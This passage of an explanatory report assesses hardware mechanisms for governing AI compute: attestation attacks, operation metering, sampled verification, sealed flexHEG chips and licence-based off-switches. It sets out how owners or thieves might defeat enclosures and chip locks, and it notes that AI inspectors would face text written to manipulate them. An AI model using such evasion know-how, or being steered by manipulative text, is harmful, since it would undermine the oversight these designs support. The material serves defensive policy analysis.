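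A second attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). It required control of the server's software, one brief visit to the machine and $159 in parts. On Intel's current system, the attack read another customer's protected memory and forged an attestation, which let a machine running software of the attacker's choice pass as a trusted one. An optional, stronger Intel setting would not have stopped the forgery. Earlier attacks on up-to-date versions of Intel's system could read data but not alter it (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

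The manufacturers do not regard such attacks as failures of their products. AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that physical attacks were out of scope and that it planned no mitigation. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel also considered them out of scope, and an update to the processor's internal code cannot fix the problem.

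That position makes some sense for a bank renting a cloud server, since the cloud company guards the building and has a reputation to lose, but much less for governance, where the suspect owns the building and can open any server whenever they like. A borrower who leased a model under the 2023 scheme would have the same access. For now, attestation is good evidence against remote attackers and against owners who would not risk tampering. Against a determined owner, it needs to be combined with physical inspection. Inspectors could in principle find a device like DDRop's, which stays in the server, but if someone has already copied a key, there may be nothing left to find.

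### Counting operations

A meter on each chip could check the totals that developers report under rules such as the EU's 10^25 threshold:

total operations = the sum, over all chips used, of (count at the end − count at the start)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. A real training run might achieve 40% of that, or about 1.4 × 10^18 operations per chip per hour. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, for example 10,000 chips running for 29 days.

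Much of the hardware needed to prove what a chip has been used for already exists. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that the H100 has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. But Nvidia built them to find faults and improve performance, and software can access them through the firmware. The chip's owner also controls the machine that reads and reports the counts, so a false figure may look the same as a true one. Ansari therefore considers the existing counters adequate for domestic regulation of cooperative providers, but the weakest option against anyone else. For stronger assurance, Ansari prefers a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure.

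*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists components that trustworthy reports of chip use might need: secure meters, counters that can only go up, protected memory and defences against tampering. These are meant to let a developer show how much compute it used without revealing its code or data.

Privacy and metering can conflict, however. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode disables detailed profiling of the GPU because a profiler could leak the protected data. An owner therefore cannot switch on confidential computing and have it sign the existing performance figures. Nvidia would have to add a signed total that is too coarse to expose anything else.

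A chip's operation counter goes up whether the chip is training one large model, training ten small ones or answering customers' queries. Even with an accurate total, the verifier still needs to know what kind of work the operations were for and which model they involved.

### Telling training from other work

Large training runs draw high power for long periods and move data between chips in a regular rhythm, while inference activity rises and falls with demand. Software can learn to distinguish the two without access to any code. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud records identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The classifiers used the cluster's power and network traffic and each machine's processor and memory activity.

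That is a good result for a cloud company deciding which customers to ask about, but it is less useful as grounds for an accusation. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of them AI training, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five flags in six would be false. Power readings alone would probably do worse, since climate simulations and financial models also keep large computers busy. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

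The 95% figure also comes from operators who were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on training disguised as something else, and their accuracy falls when a job is spread across several providers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect classification from outside signals such as power to be difficult when a state is trying to hide its activity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They suggest that giving inspectors temporary access to the code could help, because inspectors could then record the signals each kind of work produces at that site.

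### Re-running samples of a training job

A verifier can ask the owner to declare every job in a register of what each chip did, and then check that the entries are true instead of guessing. The owner and verifier then work out whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

The 10,000 chips above supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, just enough for a run of 10^25 operations. If the verifier confirms jobs that account for 7 million of those chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 could supply only about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of the threshold. The owner could still combine unexplained chip-hours from many months or sites, so the accounts have to cover every month and every site.

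The verifier confirms a training job by repeating parts of it. The owner saves copies of the weights at intervals and gives the verifier a hash of each copy and hashes of the training data. Because the hashes are fixed in advance, the owner cannot invent a different history later. The verifier picks an interval at random, loads the weights saved at its start, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the weights saved at its end. An owner who had trained on different data, or for longer than declared, would have trouble producing an interval that matched.

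Exact matching is hard because, as Aguirre and Millet point out, the same code and data can produce different weights each time. One reason is rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. AI chips add up huge numbers of rounded values, and the order can vary with the number of chips and how they divide the work. The verifier can accept small differences, which leaves some room for cheating, or the owner can record enough detail to reproduce the order.

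The larger obstacle is finding somewhere to repeat the computation. Repeating it requires the weights, data and code, which the owner will not send to a rival, and the verifier has no reason to believe a result from the owner's own computers. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the method needs a data centre both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

### A design for parties that trust none of each other's chips

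*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working paper, 2026) describes a design that tries to remove the need for a trusted chip. It assumes that the prover, a state that owns the data centre, wants to cheat undetected, and that the verifier, a rival state, would steal the prover's secrets if it could. The design separates collecting evidence from judging it.

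1. Devices called network taps sit on the cables that connect groups of AI servers to the outside. They copy all the traffic, hash it and send out only the hashes.
2. Both sides store the hashes. The prover keeps the original traffic and recalculates the hashes from it, to make sure that the verifier's taps are not sending out anything else.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The request enters an isolated facility on the prover's site through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in one direction only.
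4. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes. If it is missing or does not match, the prover has failed.
5. At least three separate computer systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, re-run the work and check it against the agreed rules.
6. The systems compare verdicts. Nothing leaves the facility unless they agree, and even then only a minimal answer goes out.

A backdoor in one side's computers could not falsify a verdict alone, because the other systems would give a different result. Both sides have to trust only simple optical components, such as fibre splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

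Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction p of the prover's jobs break the rules and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover who breaks the rules in 1% of jobs. If the prover breaks them in only 0.1% of jobs, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. Cankaya relies on the idea that a state cheating in secret fails if the verifier catches it even once.

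To account for rounding, the prover would record the chip type, the software versions, the exact weights, how work is divided between chips and how many requests are processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya has used this method to reproduce a small model's calculations exactly. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could instead replace the isolated facility. They are still slow, and one proof for a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on a single GPU.

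Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready in weeks or months using existing parts. Nobody has built the whole system. It would need guards, sensors and regular inspections to stop the prover from sending data around the taps. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the most revealing traffic runs between servers and may be too fast for the taps. The two sides would also need a way to tell cheating from a malfunction, since either could cause a mismatched hash. Cankaya published the paper as a draft and asked specialists to find its mistakes. Still, the design accounts for a hostile owner more fully than a scheme that depends on one manufacturer's keys.

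### What a record of use reveals about misuse

Most of these methods reveal little about what people do with a finished model. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a model performs roughly two operations for every weight it uses. A model using 100 billion weights therefore needs about 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer, whether the answer explains how a vaccine works or how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Power use is also practically the same.

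Attestation can help prevent misuse indirectly, by showing that a provider is running the model that evaluators tested, with the promised filters loaded. It also protects against theft, because a thief who copies encrypted weights cannot use them without a key that the custodian releases only to approved machines. But it does not stop an insider or a customer who sends harmful requests through the normal interface, and someone running an altered open-weight model at home has no reason to ask for an attestation.

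Confidential computing can make misuse harder to detect. It is designed to prevent cloud providers from reading their customers' work, so a provider cannot notice when a customer is writing malware. A model developer can still run filters inside the protected area if it controls the software there, but a customer who brings an open-weight model will probably leave them out.

A person or a machine has to read a request to tell whether it is harmful. In Cankaya's design, taps capture the text going in and out, and AI inspectors in the isolated facility could search the samples for forbidden uses. Cankaya considers the forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to catch, and concedes that the inspectors must withstand text written to manipulate them.

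Sampling is a poor fit for rare requests, however. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answering about 17 billion requests a day. The last column of the table below converts the percentages into numbers of requests.

| Random checks in a day, all clean | Share of violations ruled out, with 95% confidence | Harmful requests that could still have gone through that day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% | About 170 million |
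| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | About 17 million |
| 108,000 | Above 0.0028% | About 470,000 |

Such an audit might well detect a government secretly using its data centres for mass disinformation, but it would almost certainly miss a person who needs only 50 answers about a weapon.

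## Sealed chips with a supervising processor

Random checks can deter a state that fears exposure, but they detect violations only after they happen, and attestation fails if a server's owner is willing to open the server. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposed solution to both problems. The design places a guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything outside it, and seals both in an enclosure that reacts to intrusion. All data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, so it can stop forbidden jobs as well as report them.

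The idea comes from David Dalrymple, a computer scientist at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In his original version, every chip would enforce rules agreed by many governments, run software with no bugs, be impossible to tamper with, and report nothing to anyone. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) expected this to remove the need for chip registries, location checks and human inspections. In his talk *flexHEG* (2025), Dalrymple cited a US military research project as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible.

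ARIA commissioned three reports on the idea. In the first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), including Dalrymple, give up much of that vision because they judge key parts of it probably infeasible for early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent. Nobody could justifiably trust a new device to be flawless before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a registry to know where to go. The revised proposal is more believable, but it depends on some of the measures that the original was meant to replace.

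### One training job from start to finish

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 sealed chips under a rule that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the parts of the process, which would fit together roughly like this:

1. The developer declares which chips will work together. Each guarantee processor creates an encryption key and shares it only with the chips on that list.
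2. Data arrives encrypted. The guarantee processor decrypts it for the AI chip and records a hash of anything that came from outside the group.
3. The developer's software declares each operation as the chip performs it, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the answers. It can be far smaller than the AI chip, with perhaps 1/192 of the computing power of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.
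4. The guarantee processor adds the operations to a log and attaches the log to everything its chip sends to other chips.
5. If the next step would take the total past 10^26, the guarantee processor blocks it.
6. When training ends, the guarantee processor signs a certificate that the model took fewer than 10^26 operations. The certificate reveals nothing about the code, the data or even the exact total.

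Step 4 is harder than it looks, because chips constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip simply added what it received to what it had done, A would now report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that has contributed. When another chip's log arrives, it keeps the larger figure for each contributor and only then adds them up:

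count for chip s = the larger of (own record of s, received record of s)

total operations = the sum of these counts over all chips

A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is little beside the gigabytes that the chips exchange anyway.

The operation count would be worthless if developers could feed the results of an earlier run back in as new training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest admitting outside data only after an auditor has confirmed its origin or a waiting period has passed. With a three-month wait, a developer who tried to reach 10^27 operations through ten successive runs of 10^26 would need more than two years.

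Rules that depend on more than a total are much less developed. A full record of the declared operations might grow by 10 kilobytes per second for each chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second, and a million would produce data faster than a solid-state drive can write it. The guarantee processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves, and nobody has worked out how to do this for most rules. Petrie and Aarne consider automatic checking of such records the most valuable breakthrough a research programme could make.

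### Rules that bear on misuse

The rules that Petrie and colleagues sketch mostly concern training. A sealed chip could cap the number of operations or the amount of data used to train a model. It could also pause training at intervals for a compulsory safety test, and not resume if the model scored too high on a dangerous skill. These rules might prevent a dangerous model from being created, but they don't address the misuse of one that already exists. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the technology's most distinctive advantages to be in international governance.

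One rule, which the reports call controlled deployment, bears directly on misuse. A model trained on sealed chips could leave them only in encrypted form, and only other approved sealed chips could decrypt it, which would run it only with its safeguards in place. As in the Future of Life Institute's model lease, a thief would get nothing usable, and a foreign data centre could run the model but not copy it or remove its filters. Location rules would also help, since they could stop a smuggled chip from working away from a trusted server.

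Like attestation, controlled deployment can't help with models whose weights are already public or stop a customer whose harmful request gets past the filters. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a user searching a computer system for weaknesses, where the chip can't detect whether the user means to repair or exploit them. They also accept that determined people will always find some computing power without a guarantee processor. One of their suggestions would let small clusters run almost any job, partly because restricting computation on that scale is futile. Running a stolen model takes so few chips that this exemption could cover much of the serious misuse.

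IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (2025), an essay that builds on the three reports, goes too far when it promises users "the means to prove no misuse". A user could prove which model ran and which filters were on, but not what they did with the answers, because that happens off the chip.

### What the enclosure does

The usual way to detect a break-in is to line the enclosure with a fine mesh of conducting wire and continuously measure its electrical properties, which change if the mesh is pierced or cut. Other sensors can detect light, radiation, and unusual voltages or temperatures, and a battery keeps them all running when someone unplugs the machine. A different approach, which needs no battery, derives the chip's secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure wall, so damaging the wall destroys the key. However, producing the key may take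 seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

When the sensors detect an intrusion, the mildest response is to wipe the keys and any confidential data. The chip can then no longer sign certificates or decrypt a protected model, but the owner might still get it to do other work. A harsher response is to destroy the chip, either with thousands of built-in microscopic fuses that change state permanently or with capacitors that discharge into vulnerable circuits. The capacitors could be added to existing equipment, but the fuses would have to be part of the chip's original design. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

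How harsh the response to tampering must be depends on what the seal is for. A verifier who only wants to know what a chip has done needs only tamper evidence, since a state cheating in secret cannot risk breaking the seals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets a similar minimum. Its methods require a start-up software check that nobody can disable unnoticed, and it treats tamper-proofing as helpful but optional.

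Enforcement depends on a chip continuing to follow its rules, and traces of tampering will not deter an owner who has decided to break those rules openly. Enforcement therefore needs a tamper response that disables the chip before the owner can remove its restrictions.

Preventing misuse is mostly the harder case. A thief needs to open only one device to steal a model's weights, and discovering the broken seal a month later does not recover them. Controlled deployment therefore needs the more demanding kind of enclosure, even if the developer and the data centre are on good terms.

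Such enclosures exist for other equipment. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices sold by IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for hardware that protects cryptographic keys. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM product. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. A high cost would protect a fleet of a million chips quite well, but a single valuable set of weights much less.

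### Heat, repairs and false alarms

The IBM devices hold small processors that rarely need attention, but an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of it has to cross the sealed boundary. If the seal goes between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it goes around both, it needs openings for air or pipes for liquid, which an attacker might use to get in. Petrie and Aarne suggest two designs, neither of which has been built. One fills the air openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path. The other keeps the coolant in a closed loop and passes the heat to a second loop at the wall.

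AI hardware also breaks often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware. Opening an enclosure to replace a part looks much like tampering. Larger enclosures are easier to fit but would need repairs more often. If 5% of chips failed each year, a box of eight would have about a one-in-three chance of a failure within the year, while a sealed rack of 72 would almost certainly have one. The operator could include spare chips and leave the broken ones in place, though this suits some network layouts better than others.

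False alarms matter most when the response is destructive. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the acceptable extra cost of the whole system is 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulation demands it, and 20% with high-level political support. If false alarms destroyed 1% of chips each year, an operator would lose about 4% of them over four years. That loss alone would exceed the 1–2% limit and use up most of the 5% limit. A false alarm would do less damage if it triggered a wipe that left the chip usable, which is another reason to reserve permanent destruction for rules that need it.

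### From firmware to new silicon

There are four ways to add a guarantee processor, or something that does part of its job, to AI chips. The stronger ones generally take longer.

| Option | Where the checks run | Security | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | On the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips, in a trusted execution environment | Can prove what ran but cannot stop other work; weak against an owner with physical access | Soonest |
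| Firmware update | On small processors already inside the AI chip or its components | Harder to bypass than software, but open to some physical attacks and difficult for outsiders to audit | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Add-on module | On a replacement network card or a plug-in board | Better if an enclosure surrounds it, but easier to separate from the AI chip | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
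| New silicon | On the AI chip or its circuit board | Strongest | 3.7–7.9 years |

The figure for new silicon combines two estimates from Petrie and Aarne. Changing all the leading chip designs might take 1–4 years, and older chips would then stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7–3.9 years. If a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between 2030 and 2034. This range is optimistic for preventing misuse, because chips too old to train a frontier model can still run a stolen one.

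AI chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so outsiders can't use a firmware update, which seems the quickest option, on their own. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour the network card, which carries data between servers. Other companies can make one, and Amazon already fits its own in Nvidia systems. However, in Nvidia's large systems, the card can't monitor data exchanged between the 72 chips within a rack, because that data travels over separate, faster links. The card can also read the AI chip's memory, but a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify what it reads.

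The enclosure can also be a whole data centre. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes securing one by combining existing attestation features with tamper-evident cameras and access controls. This avoids most of the problems with heat and repairs because technicians can work inside the enclosure, but it also gives them physical access to the hardware.

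### Confidence, money and prototypes

The designers have always qualified their confidence that the proposal is feasible. In an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) were sure that some variant was feasible, but did not yet know whether it could be secure enough without making chips much slower or more expensive. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues repeated that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but added that early versions might have to compromise on security and on the sophistication of the rules. Since those two features make the proposal attractive, the feasibility of some variant is less reassuring than it seems.

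The interim report also described a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. It was never meant to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype was taking detailed power measurements. A year later, Ansari still rated flexHEG as lacking a working prototype. Both accounts can be right if a working prototype must include the enclosure and the automatic checks.

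Petrie and Aarne wanted sealed chips ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They estimated that the research would cost between $10 million and $100 million, and their estimates for its four projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. In August 2025 IFP called for a three-year public programme of about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, arguing that companies were unlikely to build one unprompted. These sums are tiny compared with what the industry spends on data centres.

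No government appears to have announced such a programme since. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, now under flexHEG co-author Nora Ammann, lists software tools for mathematical proof and their use in cybersecurity as its two technical areas. That work could help produce reliable code for a guarantee processor, but it will not build an enclosure. Anything beyond a partial version will almost certainly miss the 2027 target.

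### The cost in speed

Encrypting traffic takes computing power, and Petrie and Aarne estimate how much for an H100. They assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, on a chip capable of 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

Protecting the connection to the wider network, at 128 gigabytes per second, would take about 0.5%, compared with 3% for the faster links between neighbouring chips and 11% for the chip's own memory. A guarantee processor placed closer to the AI chip can monitor more but has a higher overhead.

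These figures leave out delays and the overhead of checking the rules. Ansari points out that no published work addresses how routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would affect performance. In the closest measurement, Asad and Grunseid found that ordinary confidential computing slowed training much more than well-configured inference. If flexHEG performed similarly, the overhead for training would exceed the 5% that its designers think regulation could justify, while the overhead for inference would stay within it. That would favour controlled deployment, which mostly concerns finished models.

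### Whether rivals could trust the same chip

A guarantee processor can be small and simple, so its makers could publish the whole design without revealing how the AI chip works. Two open designs for roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, offer a starting point. Rival states could read the design, pick finished chips at random and scan them for differences from it. They could also put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and act only when at least two agree. These safeguards are an advantage over attestation that relies on trust in Nvidia alone.

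Cankaya, whose own design avoids relying on any mutually trusted chip, doubts that openness is enough. Nobody has found a way to prove that an advanced chip was not sabotaged in its supply chain, and Cankaya expects that full protection against tampering by a highly capable state will not be possible in the near future, if ever. Openness is also harder for the enclosure, because rivals who can audit its design can also practise attacking it. Makers of the best existing enclosures keep their methods secret, partly because physical defences are easier to defeat than good encryption.

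Ansari notes that concentrating control in one processor makes it easier to protect, but this also creates a single point of failure. A flaw in shared firmware could disable the controls on every chip that runs it until the chip's owner installs a fix, and an owner who benefits from the flaw would have little reason to install one. An expiring operating licence could force owners to update.

Controlled deployment requires less trust than a treaty. A developer that leases a model to a data centre abroad has to trust the guarantee processor and the seal, and the data centre has to accept them as a condition of getting the model, but neither needs a design that both the US and Chinese governments would approve. FlexHEG's most useful contribution against misuse could therefore come from a narrower commercial product, although the reports present it chiefly as a substitute for a trusted third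 party between states. Such a product would still depend on someone building an enclosure that resists tampering by its owner.

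## Chips that need a licence to run

Under offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops when its operating licence expires, so its owner needs someone else's continuing approval to keep it running at full speed. Nobody has to find a smuggled chip or send it a command to restrict it, because its owner does not get the next licence. The chip needs no live connection, since the licence is a small signed file that the owner can download elsewhere and carry to the machine.

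### An allowance, a meter and a penalty

Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe this idea in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a study of technical features that might exempt chips from US export controls. Each chip holds an allowance of computing work. A meter subtracts from the allowance as the chip runs, and a signed licence refills it. When the allowance reaches zero, performance falls to about 1% of normal.

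O'Gara and colleagues list several things the meter could count: arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, data exchanged with other chips, energy, and clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). The choice affects which users the limit constrains. If the meter counted traffic between chips, a licence would run out quickly in a large training run but might last for months on a chip working alone. If it counted clock cycles, a licence would run out at about the same rate whatever the chip was doing.

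With the remaining 1% of their computing power, a smuggler's 10,000 unlicensed chips would still do about as much as 100 normal chips. That is too little to train a frontier model, but in theory it is enough to run two or three copies of a model that needs a few dozen chips, although the answers would be very slow. Disabling unlicensed chips completely would prevent this, but it would also make a fault in the licensing system more damaging to honest owners.

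Intel sells licences that unlock certain processor functions, under a scheme called Intel On Demand. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) compares operating licences to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and notes that some businesses already use hardware licences. These examples show that a chip can check a licence, but they are weaker evidence that a licence can withstand a determined owner. A group that could unlock 10,000 smuggled AI chips would gain a large cluster, which gives it more reason to break the licence than a customer trying to avoid Intel's fee. CNAS also warns that manufacturers do not typically design commercial hardware licences to resist well-resourced attackers with physical access.

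### A version for existing chips

In April 2024 James Petrie, who later helped design flexHEG, described a version of chip licensing that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update (*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*). A regulator signs each licence, which states how many clock cycles it allows, the identity of one chip and a serial number. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

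When the chip starts, it checks the signature and identity on the licence, and it rejects any licence whose serial number is not higher than the last one it used. It then counts down the licensed cycles and halts at zero. This is easier than what Nvidia did in 2021 when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips, because those chips had to recognise a particular kind of work rather than just count cycles.

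It is difficult to keep a secure record of which licences the chip has already used, and an owner who could rewrite that record could use one licence forever. Existing chips have permanent fuses that would store the record more safely than ordinary memory, but perhaps only tens or hundreds of them are free. If each licence used up one of 100 spare fuses and the chip had to last five years, each licence would have to run for at least 18 days, and a stolen chip might keep working for up to 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and accept only a licence made for that number. This needs no record of old licences, but the owner has to request a new licence after every restart.

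Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months, and that deployment was possible within a year. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has the essential features, but does not specify how much secure memory is free. Only Nvidia can test the estimate on its chips, because they accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the company opposes the idea.

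A firmware version would have other weaknesses. If the manufacturer released one flawed update, any chip that stayed on it could run without a licence indefinitely. Physical attacks would also remain possible, though they might be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Someone would also have to install the firmware on chips already sold. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty, or of favourable treatment in future export applications. These incentives might persuade a large cloud company, but a smuggler would ignore them, so most chips already in the wrong hands would keep working.

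### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Petrie's later design puts the licence check into the silicon and repeats it thousands of times. In Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the chip contains many small circuits called security blocks. Each one performs some simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right, and does it only while its own allowance lasts. A block works as follows:

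1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, so the part of the chip it controls does nothing.
2. The block generates a random number 128 bits long. The chip passes it to the owner, who sends it to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its secret key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. It also checks that the licence matches the number it has just generated.
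5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip until another licence arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, because each licence works only with the number it was issued for. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible numbers, so the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^25.

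Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the control on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. Petrie chose it because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. It works especially well against theft, because a thief has to unplug a chip to carry it away, and that resets every allowance to zero.

The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors, and the other parts of the block bring the total to roughly 40,000. For a chip the size of an H100:

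10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip

This is a good answer to the worry that security would use up valuable silicon, but it leaves out most of the engineering work. Engineers would have to fit thousands of blocks among circuits with very tight timing, then test that none of them stopped the chip by mistake. Only the leading chip designers could do this. The design exists on paper, and Ansari's survey lists off-switches inside the chip among the mechanisms that still require research.

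### Why thousands of copies help

An attacker normally needs only one success, while a defender has to stop every attack. Petrie aims to reverse this by placing thousands of locks next to the circuits they control. An attacker who disables a chip's only lock can use the whole chip, but with thousands they have to disable each one without damaging the chip.

If p is the chance of disabling one block without doing damage, and the chip has n blocks, the chance of unlocking the whole chip is

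P = p^n

An attacker who could defeat any single block 99.9% of the time would unlock a chip with 1,000 blocks about 37% of the time, and a chip with 10,000 blocks about once in 22,000 attempts.

This calculation holds only if an attacker must get past every block. Petrie describes the task that way in one place, but in another describes it as disabling the majority. An attacker with a 99.9% success rate would disable the majority on almost every attempt. Chipmakers routinely turn off a few faulty units and sell the rest of the chip, so a real design would have to prevent software from sending work around the blocks that were still locked.

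The formula also assumes that the attacker has to start again at each block. Copies offer no extra protection against a flaw they all share, such as a mistake in the signature check or predictable random numbers. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on the same chip.

| Type of block | How it recognises a new licence | What it does without | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | Random number and public-key signature | Any secret stored on the chip | Relies on the random numbers and the signature method |
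| Counter | A block number and a count that only goes up | Random numbers | Needs about 2,000 bits of permanent memory for daily licences over five years |
| Shared key | Random number and a secret key that the authority also holds | Public-key methods, which quantum computers might break | An attacker could try to extract the key |
| Secret bits | The licence must contain 50 bits chosen from 10,000 stored on the chip | All cryptography | Each licence reveals some of the secret |

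The last type becomes less secure with use. After about 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know up to half of the secret bits and have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new licence. If the block allowed one guess per second, trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) possibilities would take about a year. This protection is weak by the standards of cryptography, but the attacker would need to repeat the search for every such block.

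Some weaknesses would remain whatever the mixture. If the designers left any useful route through the chip without a block, an attacker could run work along it. A state with influence over the factory could add a back door during manufacture. Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips, which might reveal a change made to every chip but could easily miss one made to only a few.

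The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project outside government that has a billion dollars to spend and wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious case. Misuse may require only a few dozen chips, so the attack does not have to be practical to repeat thousands of times. This favours the embedded design, which has 10,000 weak points on each chip, over the firmware version, which has one. An attacker might well be willing to defeat one weak point on each of 40 chips, but defeating 10,000 on each is a much larger job.

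### What a licence does about each kind of misuse

| Route to misuse | Effect of an operating licence |
|---|---|
| A customer asks a hosted model for harmful help | None, because the provider's chips have valid licences |
| Someone steals model weights | Indirect: the thief needs licensed chips, older chips without the mechanism, or rented time |
| Someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model | The same, and weaker still if the model runs on consumer hardware |
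| A barred group obtains chips | Strong against stolen chips, and against smuggled ones once the authority identifies them; little effect on rented ones |
| An insider at an authorised operator abuses access | None |

Licensing makes smuggling harder to stop than theft. A shell company in Malaysia could send its chips to China, then keep applying for licences and forwarding them to the chips' new location. Each licence would have the correct random number and signature, so the authority needs another way to learn that the chips have moved, such as a location check or a random inspection.

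The licence adds a way to act against a chip after it has been smuggled. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that up to 1.5 million restricted Nvidia GPUs have reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. At present, an investigator who identifies one of these chips in China can do little about it, since American police cannot seize it there. If the chip needed a new licence every week, the licensing authority could stop it within a week by not issuing the next one.

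The mechanism can do very little to prevent misuse of a licensed operator's chips. A clock-cycle meter, like any other count of a chip's work, cannot distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one. An authority could refuse to renew the licences of a provider that tolerated abuse, but this would cut off all of the provider's customers, so officials would probably do it only in extreme cases.

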